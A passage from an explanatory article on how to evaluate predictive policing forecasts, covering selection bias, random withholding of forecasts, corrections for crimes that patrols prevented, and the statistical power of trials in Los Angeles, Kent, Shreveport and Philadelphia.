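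Timing causes a different bias. Officers tend to visit marked cells when they have no calls to answer, so many cells go unvisited on busy nights. Unvisited shifts therefore have more crime than average, and an auditor who scores only those shifts will overestimate the forecast's precision.

### Withholding forecasts at random

A random draw avoids both kinds of selection. The software produces its full list, and the draw removes some of the cells before officers see it. If a force withholds four of the 20 marked cells each month, it can expect about eight burglaries in those four. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 40 burglaries for all 20 cells under ordinary policing. One month's figure is very rough, but after a year the withheld cells would have had about 96 burglaries, and the margin of error would be around 20%.

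Comparing withheld cells with patrolled ones also shows what the patrols achieved, but it leaves some cells without extra patrols even though the force believes they are risky. The comparison can be inaccurate if patrols affect nearby cells. A police car two streets away might deter a burglar or send him into the withheld cell. Withholding the whole map on random days reduces this problem, provided the effect of a patrol does not last until the next day.

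### Estimating the crimes that patrols prevented

If a force has not withheld any forecasts, an analyst can try to add back the crimes that patrols prevented. If patrols prevented a quarter of the burglaries in the marked cells, 30 recorded burglaries imply 30 / 0.75 = 40 without patrols. If they prevented only a tenth, the figure is about 33. The corrected score depends on the share prevented, which the analyst has to get from another source.

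*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) deals with the same problem in predictions about individual cases. Police in England and Wales assess the risk of further serious violence when they attend a domestic abuse call, and victims in high-risk cases get protective services. If the services prevent an attack, a correct high-risk prediction looks like a false alarm.

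Grogger (2024) explains the correction in *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, a presentation of the earlier work. The researchers used a causal forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate how much an intervention changes the outcome for cases with particular characteristics. They then used these estimates to fill in what would have happened without the intervention. As expected, the filled-in data had more correct predictions of violence and fewer false alarms than the raw records. But officers' predictions were still poor, and in some cases worse than chance. There may have been little prevented violence to add back, since the presentation reports that the protective services had practically no effect on violence.

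The method assumes that the intervention was assigned effectively at random among cases with the same recorded characteristics. Grogger calls this a strong assumption. For patrols, it would mean that chance decided which of two similar cells got a visit. That would be wrong if officers skipped cells on busy nights and the data didn't include the number of calls that night.

### Los Angeles and Kent

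The best-known trial, reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), used random withholding to compare a self-exciting model with police crime analysts. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and three others were on its advisory board.

In Los Angeles, the model and an analyst each marked 20 boxes, each 150 metres wide, for every shift. A random draw decided which map patrols got that day. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, for a total of 510 days. In Kent, the researchers compared the two kinds of map on 58 days in early 2013 without giving either to patrols.

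Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy in the Southwest division of Los Angeles by scoring each map on the days when patrols had the other one. The table shows the hit rates there and in the two Kent districts. The last column is for a map that marked the boxes with the most crimes in the previous seven days.

| | Model | Analyst | Seven-day count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
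| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The model correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times the share of crime that the analysts did. Two-sided tests on these figures give p-values of about 0.06 in Maidstone, 0.04 in Sevenoaks and 0.002 in Southwest, so the model was probably more accurate.

But the analysts were a weak benchmark. None of them did significantly better than the seven-day count, although they spent an hour and a half to four hours a day on their maps. The Kent analyst relied mostly on where known offenders lived and spent their time, while those in Los Angeles followed clusters of very recent crimes. In the five areas studied, 8% to 19% of the analysts' boxes were in places that had no crime during the entire experiment.

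The study did not compare the model with a count of crimes over the past year, which would have been a better test. The model estimated background risk from 365 days of records, and in Southwest 97% of its boxes were the same the next day and 62% were the same after 30 days. A yearly count might have picked many of the same boxes, so the trial does not show how much the aftershock part of the model added.

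The evidence on patrols is weaker. Mohler and colleagues compared each day's crimes with the number of minutes officers had spent in the boxes. On days with the model's map, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this amounts to 7.4% less crime than with no patrols in the boxes (95% interval about 1% to 14%). On days with the analysts' maps, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

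CrimeSolutions, a US government website that summarises research on crime programmes, mistakenly describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' predictions. The 7.4% is relative to no patrols in the boxes. The two estimated effects differ by only about 0.8 standard errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The projected saving of $17 million a year for the Los Angeles police is also relative to no patrols.

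The 7.4% reduction in crime may not be an effect of patrols. The random draw decided which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went when they had time, and Mohler and colleagues suggest that new calls often cut their visits short. A day with more crime probably brings more calls and leaves less time for the boxes. Days with more patrol time would then have less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody.

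Because days were randomly assigned to the model or the analyst, total crime on the two sets of days can be compared. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 model days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In Southwest, they recorded 981 and 986 over 117 days each. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the model's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Across the three divisions, crime was about 1% lower on model days, with an interval from roughly 7% lower to 5% higher. The trial therefore provides fairly good evidence that the model was more accurate than the analysts, but not that using it reduced crime more.

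The Southwest data also allow a direct check of whether the patrols deterred crime. The model's hit rate was 4.7% when officers did not have its map and 3.9% when they did. Mohler and colleagues attributed the drop to the patrols, but it was a drop from 46 crimes to 38, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

### Shreveport

A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, came closest to testing whether a statistical forecast is more useful than an ordinary crime map, because the comparison districts also had a map and extra patrols. For 29 weeks in 2012, three police districts sent overtime patrols to 400-foot cells that a statistical model had marked, while three matched districts sent theirs to clusters of recent crimes. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated the trial in 2014 for RAND, a research organisation.

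The evaluators found no statistical evidence that property crime fell more in the districts with the model. But with only six districts, they could have missed a useful effect. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, quote the evaluators' estimate that crime would have had to fall by 30% for the trial to detect the change.

The two groups differed in more than their maps. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics, but they never did. In two of the model's districts, officers looked for people with serious criminal records and asked residents about property crime. In the third, they concentrated on truancy and drugs. Patrol time in the three districts fell from more than 1,100 hours a month in the summer to between 350 and 450 hours a month from September.

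In the first four months, property crime fell by a statistically significant 35% in the first two districts relative to their comparison districts. This result came from an exploratory analysis, though, and RAND could not tell whether the tactics or the amount of patrolling had caused the drop, so the map might not have contributed anything.

The evidence on accuracy from Shreveport comes from a back-test that the police ran before the trial. The marked cells caught 48% of property crime in the second half of 2011, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how much of the area they covered. The model's probabilities were far too high, as cells given at least a 60% chance of a crime in the coming month had one only 25% of the time. The marked cells also changed so little that the analysts soon switched from running the model every week to running it once a month. The evaluators suggest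 that the forecasts may not have given officers enough information beyond what ordinary crime analysis provided.

### Philadelphia

The Philadelphia experiment was mainly about what officers should do with a forecast. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard at roll call which cells the software had selected. The second group also had a marked car that patrolled only those cells, as far as possible, and the third had an unmarked car instead. The fourth group carried on as usual and could not see the forecasts.

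The software, HunchLab, marked three cells in each district for one eight-hour shift a day. The cells were 500 feet wide, little more than a city block. The experiment covered property crime for three months from June 2015 and violent crime for three months from November.

Ratcliffe and colleagues scored the forecasts only in the control districts, where no patrols acted on them. For property crime, the average PAI was between 8 and 25, depending on the district. These averages are unreliable because the standard deviations of the daily values were about twice as large as the averages. They also leave out the days when a district had no property crime during the shift, about 40% of the total, because the PAI cannot be calculated without crimes.

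Officers could not stay inside a single block, so the researchers measured the effect of patrols on a wider area that included the adjoining cells. In the control districts, these wider areas covered about 7% of the ground and had 68 of the 489 property crimes (14%), so crime there was only about twice as dense as in the districts overall.

The software might have done better without the experiment's rules. It had to mark three cells in every district, even the quiet ones, and it slightly randomized its selections because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same places. The researchers did not score a simpler map for comparison.

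Property crime was 31% lower in areas patrolled by marked cars than in the control districts, but the 95% interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher. Roll-call information and unmarked cars had no clear effect. Violent crime was 24% higher with marked cars, a difference that could also be due to chance. At most, the trial supports the claim that marked cars may reduce property crime. Ratcliffe and Taylor (2025), in *Policing Predicted Crime Areas*, have since put the data in a research archive.

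The marked-car areas were also about 40% less likely to have a property crime in the eight hours after the patrols ended, though this result was not statistically significant either. A lasting effect would complicate trials like the one in Los Angeles, where the map could change every morning. Mohler and colleagues assumed that one day's patrols did not affect the next day's crime.

### Why the trials had so few crimes to count

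Three city blocks rarely have a property crime in any given eight hours. Taylor and Ratcliffe report that in Philadelphia, the predicted cells had at least one on 3.3% of days in the control districts and 1.3% in the marked-car districts. Each group had five districts observed for 90 days, so these rates correspond to 15 and six days with a crime. The apparent 60% reduction comes from a difference of nine days.

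A rough formula gives the number of crimes a trial needs. Suppose two groups of cells would each have C crimes without extra patrols, and patrols in one group prevent a share r of them. If the crimes are independent, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level when

C ≥ 7.8 × (2 − r) / r²

A trial needs about 350 crimes in its comparison cells to detect a 20% reduction in crime, and about 1,500 to detect a 10% reduction. The comparison areas in Philadelphia had 68 crimes, even counting the adjoining cells.

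In practice a trial needs more crimes than this, because police districts differ from one another. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated the power of the Philadelphia design, meaning the chance that it would detect a real effect, if marked cars reduced the share of days with a property crime by 60%. They used a standard formula and then simulations based on the trial's own data:

| | Power by formula | Power by simulation |
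|---|---|---|
| As run | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of five | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts in the comparison instead of ten | 32% | 63% |
| Marked areas 15 times as large | 85% | over 99% |

The paper's title refers to the Pope's visit to Philadelphia in September 2015. Without the visit, the property-crime phase might have run longer, but the extra time would hardly have helped, because the researchers would still have been comparing the same five districts with the same five others.

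Larger areas helped most, but that calculation assumes that crime would rise in proportion to the area and that patrols would be just as effective. One car cannot cover 45 blocks as well as it covers three, though the simulations suggest that even a 12% reduction would probably be detectable in areas that large. However, a trial with such areas would no longer test the software's main selling point, its ability to pick out individual blocks.

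### Why a fall in crime does not validate the map

Even a large trial tests the forecast map only if the comparison group patrols with a simpler map. Suppose a city has 200 crimes a month, of which 40 would happen in the forecast's 20 cells and 30 in the 20 cells with the most crimes last year. If patrols prevent 20% of the crimes in the cells they visit, they will prevent eight crimes a month with the forecast and six with last year's counts. If the comparison group has no extra patrols, the trial will find eight fewer crimes a month, and the vendor may credit the software with all eight, even though patrols could have prevented six using last year's counts, which a police analyst can rank in a spreadsheet.

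The software's map prevents two more crimes a month than the other map, or 1% of the city's total, a difference that is almost impossible to detect in a field trial. If a force chose between the two maps at random each month and compared the city's total crime, it would need about 63 years with each map to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

Comparing the accuracy of the same two maps is much quicker. If the force withheld both from patrols and scored them on the same crimes, it would need roughly 500 to 1,100 crimes, depending on how much the maps overlapped. Recording that many would take two to six months. The force could then run a separate trial in larger areas to measure what share of crime its patrols prevent, and multiply that share by the number of crimes in each map's cells. This assumes that patrols are equally effective in both sets of cells, which may be wrong if a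 passing police car does not deter the extra crimes in the forecast's cells.
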